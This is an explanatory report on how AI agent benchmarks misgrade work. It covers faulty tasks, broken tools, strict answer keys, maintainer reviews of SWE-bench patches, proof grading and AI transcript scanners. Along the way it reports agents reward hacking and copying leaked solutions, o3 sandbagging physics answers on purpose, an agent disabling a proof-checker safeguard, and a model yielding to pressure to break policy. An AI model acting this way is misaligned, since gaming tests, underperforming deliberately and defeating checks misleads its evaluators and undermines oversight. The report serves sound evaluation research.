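Deciding which tasks are faulty is partly a matter of judgement. Researchers at Amazon had examined the same 50 tasks, which Kirgis and colleagues discovered only after finishing their own analysis. The Amazon team flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which Kirgis and colleagues had also flagged. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks (kappa = 0.64). If Kirgis and colleagues had excluded only the 20 tasks that both teams flagged, the pass rate would have risen to about 34% instead of 40%.

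The same transcripts showed a difference between agents that was not visible in their pass rates. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar strict pass rates, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in, for example by granting an improper refund. An airline would care about this difference because wrongly refusing a refund and wrongly granting one have different consequences, even though both count as failures.

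### Broken tools and crashed runs

A missing package or a crashed browser can stop an agent that would otherwise have succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which tool errors accounted for more than half of failed tasks. But agents often recover from such errors. In SciCode, Kapoor and colleagues found at least one tool error in 97.7% of failed runs and in every successful one, so an error message in a failed transcript doesn't prove that the error caused the failure.

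Barriers that an agent can't get past are better evidence. Kapoor and colleagues compared how often they occurred in failed and successful runs:

| Benchmark | Failed runs with a barrier | Successful runs with a barrier |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 56.4% | 2.3% |
| SciCode | 43.8% | 28.0% |
| CORE-Bench | 40.3% | 10.6% |

Much of the large contrast on AssistantBench follows from how the rubric there defined a barrier. A barrier counted only if the run ended without a final answer, and a run without an answer can hardly succeed. The other two comparisons don't have this problem, but they don't show what would have happened without the barrier, since harder tasks may need more packages and so meet more barriers. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to restart each run from the point of failure, with the fault corrected, to find out whether the agent would then succeed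 or make another mistake.

Changing the setup and rerunning the test takes less work and can also help find the cause. Kirgis and colleagues report that when researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce installed Python packages that were missing from a cybersecurity evaluation, performance rose by 10%. The research organisation Epoch AI found that better agent software raised the performance of leading models on SWE-bench by as much as 20%. The second result is a less clear example of a false fail, because a model with poor tools really does fail the task. Whether that failure matters depends on whether the score is meant to describe the model or the whole system.

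Some failures occur before the agent does anything. Desai and colleagues examined 746 failed SWE-Marathon runs and set aside 141 (19%) because the test system had crashed before the agent took its first step. If an agent passes 25 of 100 runs and 19% of its 75 failures (about 14) are such crashes, excluding them raises its pass rate from 25% to 29%. Reviewers can identify these crashes without close reading because the transcripts contain no steps.

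Some of the remaining failures don't show a lack of ability. Desai and colleagues attributed 526 of the 746 failures to the agent and classified 81 of these as reward hacking, their term for exploiting the test. An agent that spends its time on a shortcut and gets caught deserves a zero, but that score doesn't show whether it could have done the work legitimately.

### Conflicting instructions, strict grading and refusals

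An agent may receive conflicting instructions from the benchmark, the software around the model and the model's provider. Under AssistantBench's instructions, agents should return a blank answer if they can't find the information. The instructions in the agent software that Kapoor and colleagues used were to return some text and mark the attempt as unsuccessful. Some models followed the software's instructions and explained what they couldn't find, and the benchmark graded the explanation as a wrong answer.

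AssistantBench also instructs agents not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes followed this instruction so strictly that it declined to answer even after finding the information it needed. This is a false fail if the benchmark is meant to measure whether the model can find the information, but not if it is meant to measure whether a user would get an answer.

Automatic checks can reject correct answers because of their form, as IPI's answer key did when Benny wrote a fraction in the wrong form. On CORE-Bench, Mohl and colleagues found that "light blue" was marked wrong where the key had "blue", and that some tasks required an exact number without specifying how many digits to give. Kirgis and colleagues report that overly narrow numerical ranges on the same benchmark led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy. A scoring bug in HCAST, METR's collection of software tasks, led to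 a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These errors are among the easiest to correct, because evaluators can fix the check and regrade the old submissions without any new runs.

Refusals are common in tests of dangerous abilities. The UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 transcripts and found one model that refused roughly 30% of its tasks. The model entered its refusals through the tool for submitting answers, so they looked like ordinary wrong answers in the results. In other runs, a model stopped working on the task without explanation, which is harder to recognise. A refusal is a valid result if the aim is to predict what an ordinary user would get, but it is a false fail if the aim is to find out whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, because someone might find a way around it.

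A model may also fail on purpose. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer some physics questions incorrectly because doing too well would bring a penalty. The answers alone would suggest that o3 didn't know the physics, and the transcript revealed the plan only because o3 had written it down.

### The fate of SWE-bench Verified

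In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks that people had checked. OpenAI stopped using it in 2026. Auditors have found errors that make scores too high or too low.

Scores can be too high when agents can read the later history of the project they are repairing, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in the Django task. Programmers had reported this loophole publicly in 2025, and Mohl and colleagues still found it in the version they ran in 2026. They also found bug reports that gave the exact correction and named the files to change. An agent that follows such a report breaks no rule, but its pass shows only that it can carry out a correction someone else has worked out.

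Scores can be too low because some hidden tests check for things that aren't in the bug report, such as a particular directory name. Mohl and colleagues describe agents that failed for this reason even though they fixed the reported bug in a reasonable way. The transcript alone may not reveal these cases, so the reviewer also needs to compare the hidden test with the instructions.

There is no reliable overall rate for either kind of error. Shao and colleagues confirmed a shortcut in 23 of the 106 SWE-bench Verified transcripts (21.7%) they had selected as suspicious, so the rate for the whole benchmark could be far lower. Without rates for both kinds of error, nobody can say whether a published score on SWE-bench Verified is too high or too low overall.

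Newer benchmarks can have the same weaknesses, including SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and harder tasks, also from real software projects. Shao and colleagues confirmed shortcuts in 14 of 130 suspicious SWE-bench Pro transcripts. In one task, the agent could find the developers' fix through public information about the project's history, and in another, it could read both the finished code and the hidden tests.

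## What do experts find when they read AI work that passed?

An agent can fix a bug without taking shortcuts, pass a fair set of tests and still write code that a software project would reject. Developers propose changes to a project as pull requests, and the maintainers responsible for the project's code decide whether to merge them. METR has twice compared the results of automatic tests with judgments of whether the code was good enough to merge.

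### Four passing submissions in 2025

METR's August 2025 *Research Update* tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. One task was to write a function that slices text by visible characters, so that it never cuts an emoji in half. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The tests came from the developers' original pull requests, and the model never saw them. It passed all the tests for a task 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

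METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions, one per task, and judged that none was ready to merge. Eleven of the 15 had already failed the tests, so only the other four are evidence about whether work that passes is finished. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing errors, and two had other quality problems. One of the four got the core function wrong, and it is the only clear false pass if the task was to make the function work.

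The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make the four passing submissions mergeable, about a third of the time the whole job had taken. They call these estimates very rough, and the projects' maintainers did not make them. The sample is also very small. If maintainers would accept half of such work, they would still reject all four submissions about one time in 16.

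### Four maintainers and 296 patches

For the larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR paid four maintainers to review solutions (patches) to 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. The 296 AI patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Apparently 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

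The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch. They either accepted it or requested changes and gave a main reason. The projects' usual automatic checks would not run on old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also told them to overlook missing tests, the fault that all four passing submissions had shared in 2025.

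METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged in the past, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of those. It therefore reports the results both as they stood and as a percentage of this human baseline:

| | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests | about 58% | about 58% |
| Passed the tests and the maintainer's review | about 23% | about 33% |
| Gap | 34.9 points | 24.2 points |

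The percentages in the first two rows follow from METR's two gaps. If t is the average pass rate on the tests and m is the share that maintainers also accepted, then t − m = 34.9 and t − m/0.68 = 24.2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives m(1/0.68 − 1) = 10.7, so m is about 23 and t about 58. Maintainers therefore accepted about four in ten of the patches that passed the tests, or nearly six in ten after dividing by 0.68.

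METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 of the failing patches, from 27 tasks, and they found valid patches for only one task. This suggests that the tests failed few valid patches, although METR did not choose the 31 at random.

The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so it is unclear whether pytest has higher standards or its reviewer was stricter. All three projects showed a gap, though, and the unadjusted gap fell only from 34.9 points to 23.8 when METR used a more lenient standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable.

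Converting a gap in pass rates into another measure can make it look much larger. METR often reports a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes measured by test results and 8 minutes measured by maintainers' decisions. SWE-bench Verified has few long tasks, so these horizons are less stable than METR's usual ones. METR also found weak evidence that maintainers' acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not significant at the 5% level.

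### What the adjustment assumes

Suppose maintainers accept 34% of the patches they review from one model. METR divides this by the human baseline of 68% to get 50%. METR reasons that maintainers would accept only 68% of the model's patches even if all of them were as good as the human ones, so the model achieved half of what was possible.

This works if reviewers' strictness and inconsistency affect human and AI patches alike, and if they never accept a bad patch by mistake. Let q be the share of the model's patches that are as good as the human ones, and f the chance that a reviewer accepts a worse one. The share accepted is then

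m = 0.68q + f(1 − q)

METR sets f to zero in its calculation. If f is instead 0.1, meaning that reviewers accept one worse patch in ten, q is (0.34 − 0.1)/(0.68 − 0.1), or 41%. The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty.

| Assumption | Share as good as the human patches |
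|---|---|
| Baseline of 68%, no bad patches accepted | 50% |
| Baseline of 68%, one worse patch in ten accepted | 41% |
| Baseline of 54%, no bad patches accepted | 63% |
| Baseline of 80%, no bad patches accepted | 43% |

The baseline may also be biased. Maintainers may have recognised some human patches, since their own projects had merged them, and so accepted more than they otherwise would. In that case 68% is too high and the adjustment understates the AI's performance. But the human patches covered a random half of the tasks, while an AI patch counted as reviewed only if it had passed the tests, which presumably happened more often on easy tasks. If maintainers also accept human patches more readily on easy tasks, the right baseline is above 68% and the adjustment overstates the AI's performance. Comparing each AI patch with the human patch for the same task would avoid this second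 problem.

Even a perfect adjustment would not make the comparison between people and AI fair, because the human developers had been able to revise their work after comments from reviewers, while the agents had one attempt. METR expects that better instructions would fix many of the faults, and it doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable code. The study also used only one agent setup, and old issues without the usual checks. It supports the narrower conclusion that a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified did not mean that an agent could resolve 60% of such issues to a maintainer's satisfaction in one attempt.

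### Poor style or broken function?

METR's maintainers chose between three main reasons for rejecting a patch: the code was of poor quality (for example, too long or contrary to the project's conventions), it broke something elsewhere in the project, or it did not properly solve the problem. If the task was to fix a bug, only the last two reasons make the pass false. The 24-point gap therefore probably overstates the rate of false passes on the stated task, unless maintainers missed many broken patches.

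Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, they accepted barely more patches but rejected many more for quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models. Rejections for quality are less dependable than rejections for other reasons, because graders in Messer, Brown and colleagues' *How Consistent Are Humans When Grading Programming Assignments?* (2025) barely agreed on elegance or readability.

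Stronger tests can find some of the broken patches. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examines 90 patches for the web framework Django that had all passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. Sixty failed a stronger set of tests and 30 passed. AI agents and the three researchers then examined the patches and reversed 11 of these verdicts. Eight patches that had failed the stronger tests were correct. In seven of these cases the test required a detail that was not in the bug report, such as the name of a helper function, and in the eighth the test was broken. Three patches that had passed both sets were wrong because they mishandled an input that no test covered.

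That leaves 55 false passes out of 90. This proportion doesn't indicate how common false passes are, because the researchers chose 60 of the patches for having failed the stronger tests. But it does show that neither the stronger tests nor a reader's first suspicion should decide whether a patch is correct. For the three hidden failures, the deciding evidence was a particular input on which the official fix worked and the patch did not, much as the list 1, 2, 9 exposes the `median` function that computes a mean.

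Maintainers miss functional faults as well. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines 30 fixes that coding agents wrote to make software faster and that maintainers merged. When the researchers timed them, 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 made no significant difference or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the old, slow code also passed the tests that came with the fix, so passing them did not show that the software had become faster.

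*Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) tracked 6,774 merged AI pull requests and 5,044 human ones from the same projects. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the AI pull requests. If 10% of the human ones needed a fix, about 15% of the AI ones would. A maintainer's acceptance is therefore weak evidence that code works, and METR's reviewers, who couldn't run the projects' own checks, probably accepted some broken patches. The comparison doesn't prove that agents are more error-prone, since people may give them different kinds of work.

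### Have newer models closed the gap?

Nobody seems to have repeated METR's blinded review with the models of late 2026. METR's *Notes*, which lists its smaller studies, contained no repeat as of 16 November. The models in the original study are now old, and SWE-bench Verified has little left to measure. Vals AI, which has archived the benchmark, lists success rates between 90% and 100% for Claude Opus 5 at every difficulty level.

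GitHub records which pull requests get merged, but public merge rates may not be a good substitute for expert review. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, found that in a sample of 2,019 pull requests from users of Anthropic's coding tool, the pull request's author did the merging in 95% of cases, and nobody else had approved 90% of them. A merge in this setting usually means that the person who asked for the code was satisfied with it, often within half an hour.

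Hua used the temporary loss of a model to test whether a better model raises the merge rate. In June 2026, a US export-control order made Claude Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-bench Pro. Compared with developers who had never used Fable 5, the 297 affected developers had a merge rate only 1.4 points higher when Fable 5 was available (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3). More than 90% of their pull requests were already being merged before Fable 5 arrived, so a better model could raise the rate only slightly. The result is a reason to distrust merge rates at least as much as benchmark scores.

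FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, is closer to what METR did. Cognition sells a coding agent called Devin, and one of its own models is in the ranking. Maintainers write down in advance what would make them accept a patch, and tests and AI graders apply these criteria, so the maintainers don't read each patch. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. A patch scores zero if it fails any "blocker", a criterion that would stop a merge. The other criteria, such as readability, only affect the size of the score.

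In one task from a C++ project, the agent had to create a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning that the program prints. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the standard error stream. The output was identical to that of a correct solution, so no test of the program's current behaviour could have caught the problem. But if a developer later changed `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of these warnings would go to the file. For this reason, the maintainer had made using the function for every line a requirement for accepting the code.

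In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. These are weighted rubric scores, not merge rates, and Cognition designed large tasks with brief instructions. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of tasks and criteria. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, scored 47.5% on the previous version and 26.3% on this one. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the previous version also gave zero to runs that had consulted a source containing the solution, so scores depended partly on how the model reached its solution.

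On hard tasks, newer models still fall well short of what maintainers ask for. *SWE-Gate* (2026), which tests function separately from reviewers' other requirements, also found many patches that passed only the functional tests. It is unknown whether the gap has narrowed on ordinary bug fixes like those METR studied.

### How teachers mark a right answer with wrong reasoning

In mathematics and physics, the product may be a single number, so a reviewer has to read the working instead of the code. *Grading student problem solutions* (Henderson, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2004) examined how 30 physics instructors in Minnesota weighed the final answer against the working. Each instructor graded the same solutions to an exam problem from 0 to 10. Two of the solutions, D and E, had the correct final answer. Solution D included detailed reasoning but contained two mistakes that cancelled out. Solution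 E was a short series of unexplained equations, none of them clearly wrong.

The mistakes in D were real physics errors. *Physics postgraduate teaching assistants' grading approaches* (2016), which uses the same solutions, describes them as a misreading of the situation and a misuse of energy conservation. Henderson and colleagues had boxed the errors, so overlooked errors cannot explain why the instructors disagreed. Twelve gave D the higher mark, 13 gave E the higher mark, and 5 marked them equally.

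Henderson and colleagues analysed the interviews with six of the instructors, all from a research university:

| Instructor | D: reasoning with two errors | E: equations only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 6.8 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 10 | 7 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Average | 8.05 | 8.2 |

The averages are almost the same, but the instructors were applying different rules. Most said they wanted to see reasoning, but they were reluctant to take marks from a solution that might be right, and they tended to fill in the missing steps of E with correct physics of their own. Henderson and colleagues explain the marks by where each instructor placed the burden of proof. Instructor 1 gave credit only for understanding that the student had demonstrated. The other five deducted marks only for evidence of a misunderstanding, or a few for not following instructions, so a student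 who wrote less gave them fewer reasons to deduct marks.

Both solutions pass when graded against an answer key. If the question is whether the student can reason correctly about the problem, reading the solutions shows that D is a false pass but doesn't settle whether E is. Evaluators who have people read an AI model's working need to decide in advance whether cases like E pass. Otherwise, a model that writes terse solutions may gain or lose several points depending on who marks them.

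### Answer accuracy and proof grading in 2025

In a mathematical proof, the solver has to show every necessary step, and a missing one counts as an error. Two 2025 studies applied this standard to AI models and found much less ability than answer scores had suggested.

In *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025), Sheng, Lyu and colleagues turned olympiad-style inequalities into questions with short answers, such as the best constant for which an inequality holds. These answers are easy to check, but a model can find them without a proof. Suppose a and b are non-negative and add up to 2, and the question asks for the smallest value of a² + b². A solver who tests only equal values tries a = b = 1 and gets 2, which is correct. If the question asks for the largest value instead, the same test gives 2 again, but the correct answer is 4, reached when a = 2 and b = 0. A sound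 solution uses the identity a² + b² = 2 + (a − b)²/2, which answers both questions.

Sheng and colleagues used four AI judges to check solutions for this kind of argument from a special case, logical gaps, unjustified approximations and calculation errors. A solution counted only if the answer was right and all four judges accepted the steps. Accuracy dropped by as much as 65.5 percentage points compared with checking only the answer, and even OpenAI's o1 scored below 10%. Requiring four approvals is a strict standard. If each judge wrongly rejected 5% of sound solutions, independently of the others, about 19% of them would fail, which could explain part of the drop but nowhere near all of it.

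In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave models the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad soon after their release, when contamination was unlikely. Human experts marked each written proof out of seven, as in the contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about a quarter of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%. Similar models were doing well at the time on contests that ask only for a number. Part of this contrast comes from the difficulty of the Olympiad problems, so it measures the effect of reading the proofs less directly than Sheng and colleagues' comparison, which scored the same solutions twice.

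Both results are out of date, so the 2025 models' low marks are weak evidence about today's models. In July 2025, a version of Gemini earned 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the contest's coordinators marked its proofs. By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

### The rules behind correct puzzle answers

In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) looked for the same weakness in abstract puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked for the rule in words as well as the finished grid, and judged whether the rule was the intended one, an unintended one that fit the examples, or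 wrong.

Suppose a puzzle's intended rule is to keep the topmost shape, but the topmost shape is also the smallest in every example. "Keep the smallest shape" then fits all the examples, and it gives the right grid on the test if the coincidence continues. When the puzzles came as text, some models matched people's accuracy on the grids, but the best models stated the intended rule much less often than people did. When the puzzles came as images, accuracy fell sharply, but the models often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Grid accuracy alone would have overstated the models' grasp of the intended rules with text and understated it with images.

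Models have since become far more accurate on such puzzles. Higher accuracy makes it less likely that they depend on coincidences, especially if the tests vary the features that used to coincide, but it doesn't show which rule they use. A model's stated rule is also imperfect evidence, because the model may not have used it. Testing the model on a new grid with the smallest shape at the bottom would show which of the two rules it uses, without relying on its own account.

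### Proofs that a computer can check

For formal proofs, the automatic check already inspects all of the work. A formal proof is written in a language precise enough for a computer to check, such as Lean. A small program called the kernel verifies that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and it rejects the proof if it finds a single gap. Three unit tests show that `median` works on three lists, while a formal proof could show that it works on every list. No such proof could exist for the version that computes the mean, because it gives the wrong answer for 1, 2, 9.

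On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than five years to read without a break at ten seconds a line. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein also confirmed a later version of 76,000 lines by computer, as he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

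People have to read the statement of the theorem, because the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement, not that the statement means what people think it means. Suppose somebody sets out to prove that `median` is correct but mistakenly writes a statement that covers only lists whose length is both odd and even. No such list exists, so the statement is true of any function, and the kernel will accept a proof of it even for a function that computes the mean.

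This part of the work is short for the Riemann hypothesis, which says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the known ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, expresses this in a few lines. A reader has to confirm that those lines exclude the right zeros and that the library defines the zeta function in the usual way. The reader must also check that the proof adds no assumptions and that nobody has tampered with the checker. Tampering is a real concern because Zheng and colleagues caught an agent turning off a safeguard in a proof checker. Running the proof through separate checkers guards against this.

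If the statement is right and the checker is sound, a formal proof that passes shows that the theorem is true. It is weaker evidence of what an AI system can do by itself. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) quotes Alpöge, who describes guiding the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end. The finished proof would be equally valid whoever had supplied the ideas, so dividing the credit between them would take a transcript of their work.

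Most AI work can't be checked this way, because nobody can fully specify what it has to achieve. A programmer could state formally that a warning must go to the standard error stream, and Claude Opus 4.8's code would satisfy that. But the maintainer's objection was about what might happen when somebody changed the code later, and the benchmark includes it only because a person who knew the project thought of it.

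## Can an AI model do the inspecting?

Expert readers can inspect only a small part of what AI systems now produce. Mohl and colleagues point out that a single task in some agent evaluations uses 100 million to 1 billion tokens. AI scanners can read every transcript, but how far an evaluator can trust them depends on what they have to find and how carefully someone has tested them.

### Building a scanner

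A scanner for anything subtler than a keyword consists of an AI model, a rubric and instructions for applying it. Two tools for building one are Docent, from the laboratory Transluce, and Inspect Scout, an open-source library that Meridian Labs developed with the UK AI Security Institute. Dubois and colleagues divide the work into seven steps, which they illustrate with a scanner for refusals in hacking exercises:

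1. Define the purpose. Models had scored lower than expected, and the researchers wanted to know whether the evaluation had worked.
2. Prepare a database of logs. They removed incomplete runs and kept 1,247 transcripts from four models.
3. Explore the logs. In some low-scoring runs, the agent called a step "too dangerous" and stopped. A search for words such as "sorry" turned up a few cases but missed refusals in other words.
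4. Refine the question. "Did the evaluation work?" became "Did refusals cause failures?"
5. Develop the scanner. The rubric had four categories: no refusal, partial refusal (the agent objects but then makes progress), indirect refusal (it avoids the task without saying so) and critical refusal (it never attempts the task). In early trials the scanner sometimes carried on with the hacking exercise instead of grading the transcript, so the researchers clarified its instructions.
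6. Validate the scanner against human labels.
7. Use the results, for example to rerun the tasks that a model refused.

The sixth step needs transcripts that were not used in the fifth, because anyone can adjust a rubric until it fits a particular set of examples. The safe procedure is to refine the scanner on one set of transcripts, freeze it, and compare its output with human labels on another set.

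The refusal scanner chose the right category for 99.0% of 400 transcripts that a researcher had labelled. Its F1 score for telling refusals from other runs, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one figure, was 0.998, where 1 is perfect. But Dubois and colleagues then widened the definition of an indirect refusal to include agents that give up and call the task unsolvable, and compared the new version with the same validation set, so the final scanner had no fresh test. They also name GPT-5 as the scanner's model in one sentence and Claude Sonnet 4 in the next. This matters because, as they say, a scanner needs new validation whenever its model changes.

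Mohl and colleagues kept the two sets separate. Their scanners checked for four kinds of flaw: access to answers, broken tools, tasks an agent could pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. Each transcript got a grade from 0 to 3, and a grade of 2 or more counted as a flag. On the `median` task, an agent that opened the leftover `solution.py` but still failed would get a 2 for access to answers, and one that copied the file and passed would get a 3.

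Flaws were rare in the first set, so the researchers also created some. In one version, they gave agents the correct answer and told them not to reveal it. Many agents still did the task honestly, and sometimes failed it, and their transcripts seldom showed a clear sign of the leak. When the researchers had agents announce that they knew the answer, the scanners almost always noticed. These announcements are much easier to catch than real cases, and Mohl and colleagues rightly left all the artificial runs out of their results.

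### What the error rates imply

Call a run faulty if it contains the flaw in question. *Sensitivity* (also called recall) is the share of faulty runs that the scanner flags. *Specificity* is the share of the other runs that it leaves unflagged. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are right. Mohl and colleagues report these rates for two scanner models on the second set:

| Flaw | GPT-5.4: sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | Sonnet 4.6: sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
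|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to answers | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| Unclear answer format | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| Open to guessing | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Tool failure | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

The sensitivity estimates are rough. Reviewers confirmed access to answers in 62 runs, and GPT-5.4 had flagged 52 of them, or 84%. But the reviewers had deliberately read a larger share of the flagged transcripts than of the unflagged ones, so each of the 10 misses represents more transcripts than each flagged run does. Weighting the runs to correct for this lowers the estimate to 70%, with a 95% interval from 58% to 84%.

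The model judges did worst on tool failures, and reviewers confirmed only 10 of these. Commands fail in many good runs, so a judge has to separate real faults from obstacles the benchmark's designers intended. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves agents to install the Python packages they need, and GPT-5.4 often reported this as a fault. Sonnet 4.6 correctly treated it as part of the benchmark but missed most of the real tool failures.

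Precision also depends on how common the flaw is. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 runs (5%) gave the agent access to the answer. GPT-5.4 would flag 0.70 × 50 = 35 of them, and also 0.16 × 950 = 152 of the others:

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | A flag from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs flagged, of 50 | 35 | 21 | about 38 |
| Other runs flagged, of 950 | 152 | about 48 | 190 |
| Share of flags that are right | 19% | 31% | 16% |

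In the study itself, 39% of GPT-5.4's flags were right because faulty runs were more common there (roughly 15%, judging from the published rates).

A scanner with these rates is still useful for choosing what to read. Someone who read the 187 transcripts flagged by GPT-5.4 would find 35 faulty runs, while 187 transcripts picked at random would contain about nine. But the flag rate itself, 18.7%, would be a very poor estimate of how often the flaw occurs. An evaluator who knows the error rates can correct it:

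p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Here p is the true share of faulty runs, f is the share flagged, Se is sensitivity and Sp is specificity. This gives (0.187 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.84 − 1) = 0.05, as expected. But small errors in specificity change the estimate a lot. The 95% interval for GPT-5.4's specificity runs from 0.82 to 0.86, and at the same flag rate those two values give estimates of 1.3% and 8.4%.

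Specificity also varies between benchmarks. The scanners flagged nearly all CVE-Bench runs for access to answers, probably because finding hidden information is part of a hacking task. In a customer-service benchmark, the simulated customer told the agent which order contained a tablet. GPT-5.4 treated this as a leaked answer and gave it the highest grade, 3, while Sonnet 4.6 and the human reviewer gave it 0. A specificity of 0.84 measured in one study could therefore be badly wrong for a new benchmark.

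### When the human labels are wrong

These rates are calculated as if the human labels were always correct. Suppose a perfect scanner flags all 50 faulty runs and nothing else, but the people checking it recognise only 40 of them as faulty. They would count the other 10 flags as false alarms and report a precision of 80%.

Mohl and colleagues' five reviewers often disagreed, with good reason, about whether an example was a violation, and they settled ambiguous cases together. The paper doesn't report how often they agreed beforehand, so readers can't tell whether the scanners agreed with a reviewer less often than a second reviewer would have.

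On the test set, the reviewers could see the scanners' output while they labelled. This could have improved the labels, since a scanner sometimes points to evidence that a person would overlook. It could also have biased reviewers towards the scanner's answer, which Dubois and colleagues advise hiding from raters where possible.

The results offer weak evidence that this happened. The weighted kappa between GPT-5.4 and the human grades for answer formats was 0.19 on the development set, where reviewers worked without the scanners, and 0.74 on the test set. Agreement rose in seven of the eight combinations of flaw and model, although scanners would normally do worse on new transcripts than on those used to refine them. The test set included different benchmarks, which may explain some or all of the rise. Relabelling a sample of the test transcripts without the scanners' output would help settle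 the question.

A scanner's measured accuracy can also depend on whose judgments it is compared with. Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Docent to look for faulty tasks in tau-Bench Airline. It flagged 33 of the 50 tasks, including 24 of the 25 that the researchers judged faulty after checking by hand, so nine flags counted as false. But an Amazon team that had examined the same tasks judged four of those nine faulty. Sonnet 4.5 had flagged all 24 tasks on Amazon's list, so its sensitivity was 100% by that standard. Its precision was 73% against either list, but it was that high mainly because about half the tasks were faulty. If only 5% were faulty and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 12%.

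### AI models as graders of student code

Grading experiments have had the same problem with human labels. *Applying Large Language Models to Enhance the Assessment of Java Programming Assignments* (Grandel, Schmidt and Leach, 2025) reports a test of a tool called GreAIter in three courses at Vanderbilt University. The tool gave GPT-4 a rubric with a correct and an incorrect example for each criterion, and the model had to quote the relevant part of the student's code before marking it correct or incorrect. Over 15 assignments and 22,175 such decisions, it found 972 real mistakes, apparently without missing any, and reported 392 that did not exist, a precision of 71%.

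That perfect sensitivity is less impressive than it sounds, because it was measured against grades that had been corrected using GreAIter's own findings. Grandel and colleagues had planned to use the course's original grades, but the tool kept finding mistakes that the graders had overlooked. Any mistake that both the graders and GreAIter missed still counts as correct code. The introductory course provides somewhat better evidence. Its corrected grades contain 805 mistakes, of which the graders had originally found 286, and GreAIter found all 286. But the mistakes that busy graders notice are probably the easier ones to find.

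The graders in that course had missed the other 519 mistakes, or 64%. Most of these (355) were missing or unhelpful comments. The graders' accuracy was still 97.1% because most of the code was correct. A grader who never marked anything wrong would have scored 95.5%.

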